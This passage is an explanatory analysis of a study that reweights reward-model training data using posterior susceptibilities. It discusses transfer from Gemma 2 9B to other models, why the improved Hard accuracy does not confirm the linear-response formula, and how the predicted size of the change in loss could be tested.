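Wang and colleagues also retrained three other models with the weights they had computed for Gemma 2 9B. With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter version. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, it rose by only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6) with the main target and 1.9 points (standard error 1.1) with the more detailed target.

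The weights came from a posterior around a single network, so they might not work in other models. The Gemma results suggest that they capture something about the data that related models learn in similar ways. If so, a team could compute susceptibilities on a small model and apply the weights to a larger one. The Llama result was weak, however, so the same data may not have the same effect on every model of similar size.

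### Why success doesn't confirm the linear formula

The reward-model study shows that patterning can produce a useful change in a model with 9 billion weights. But several features of the experiment prevent it from testing whether the posterior derivative correctly predicts retraining.

The reweighting was large. The coupling αβ was about 1.0 for the main target and 1.4 for the more detailed one, so the prescribed changes were about as large as the losses. For the main target, the weights had a mean near 1 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3 percent of them were negative. For the more detailed target, the standard deviation was 0.92 and 18.1 percent were negative.

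A negative weight trains the model to increase its loss on a pair. Wang and colleagues instead swapped the chosen and rejected answers and gave the swapped pair a positive weight. The resulting gradient points in the intended direction, but its size is multiplied by e^f, where f is the score of the originally chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If f is 2, the gradient is 7.4 times as large as the formula prescribes. The training objective therefore differed from the one in the linear calculation.

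Wang and colleagues also chose the target and strength after retraining models with various settings and comparing their accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Neither benchmark was therefore an independent final test, and RM-Bench had also supplied the observables. The tuning probably didn't create the main result, because the five-seed average of 14.2 points was higher than the 12.2 points they report for a single run. But a good outcome after a search over settings doesn't show that the formula would have picked that setting in advance.

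All five patterned models used the same weights, which came from a single estimate of the susceptibilities. The standard errors therefore include differences between training runs but not errors in the posterior sampling.

Wang and colleagues say that linear response theory supplies the direction of the reweighting, but that its usefulness at this strength is "an empirical finding of this paper, not a consequence of the theory". Many directions might reduce a model's preference for long answers, so comparing the computed direction with random changes to it, or with a direction from EK-FAC influence functions, would show how much the result depends on the posterior covariance.

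### Measuring the size of the response

Neither the rankings nor the patterning experiments can reveal an error in scale, because the LDS does not depend on scale and researchers tune the strength of patterning.

Kreer and colleagues tried values of nβ from 100 to 3,000 and values of γ from 1,000 to 100,000 on CIFAR-10, so the linear formula's factor for a flat direction, nβ/γ, ranged from 0.001 to 3. Their ranking of predictions mostly held across these settings, as a ranking can when most predictions grow or shrink together, but the sizes of the predictions can't be right at every setting.

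Luo and colleagues, who also used the BIF, report it as a correlation and avoid comparing absolute influence values between checkpoints.

The reward-model study does contain the numbers needed to predict the size of the change in loss. About 11 percent of its training pairs come from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter style bias. The average susceptibility of the Hard chat loss to these pairs is −0.074. Multiplied by nβ = 300, this predicts that moving 1 percent of the total weight toward OffsetBias will lower the loss by about 0.22. The average susceptibility over all the training pairs should be zero, but the estimate is −0.027 because the program estimated the average loss from small batches. Subtracting this error reduces the predicted fall to 0.14.

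A researcher could test this prediction by choosing nβ, γ and the observable in advance, then training pairs of models with the same seeds, one on the old data weights and one on the new. Repeating the test with changes of 0.5 and 2 percent would show whether the response is proportional to the change. Because the prediction is for an average over a distribution of model parameters, the researcher could also measure that average around each retrained model. This would distinguish an error in the posterior calculation from a difference between the average and a single network's loss.

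Such a test needs many runs because of seed noise. In the reward-model study, the difference in Hard accuracy between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. If the reweighting were a tenth as strong and the response were linear, Hard accuracy would rise by 1.4 points. Measuring that rise with a standard error of 0.3 points would take about 80 pairs of runs. Fewer might be enough if the test measured loss, which may be less noisy than accuracy.
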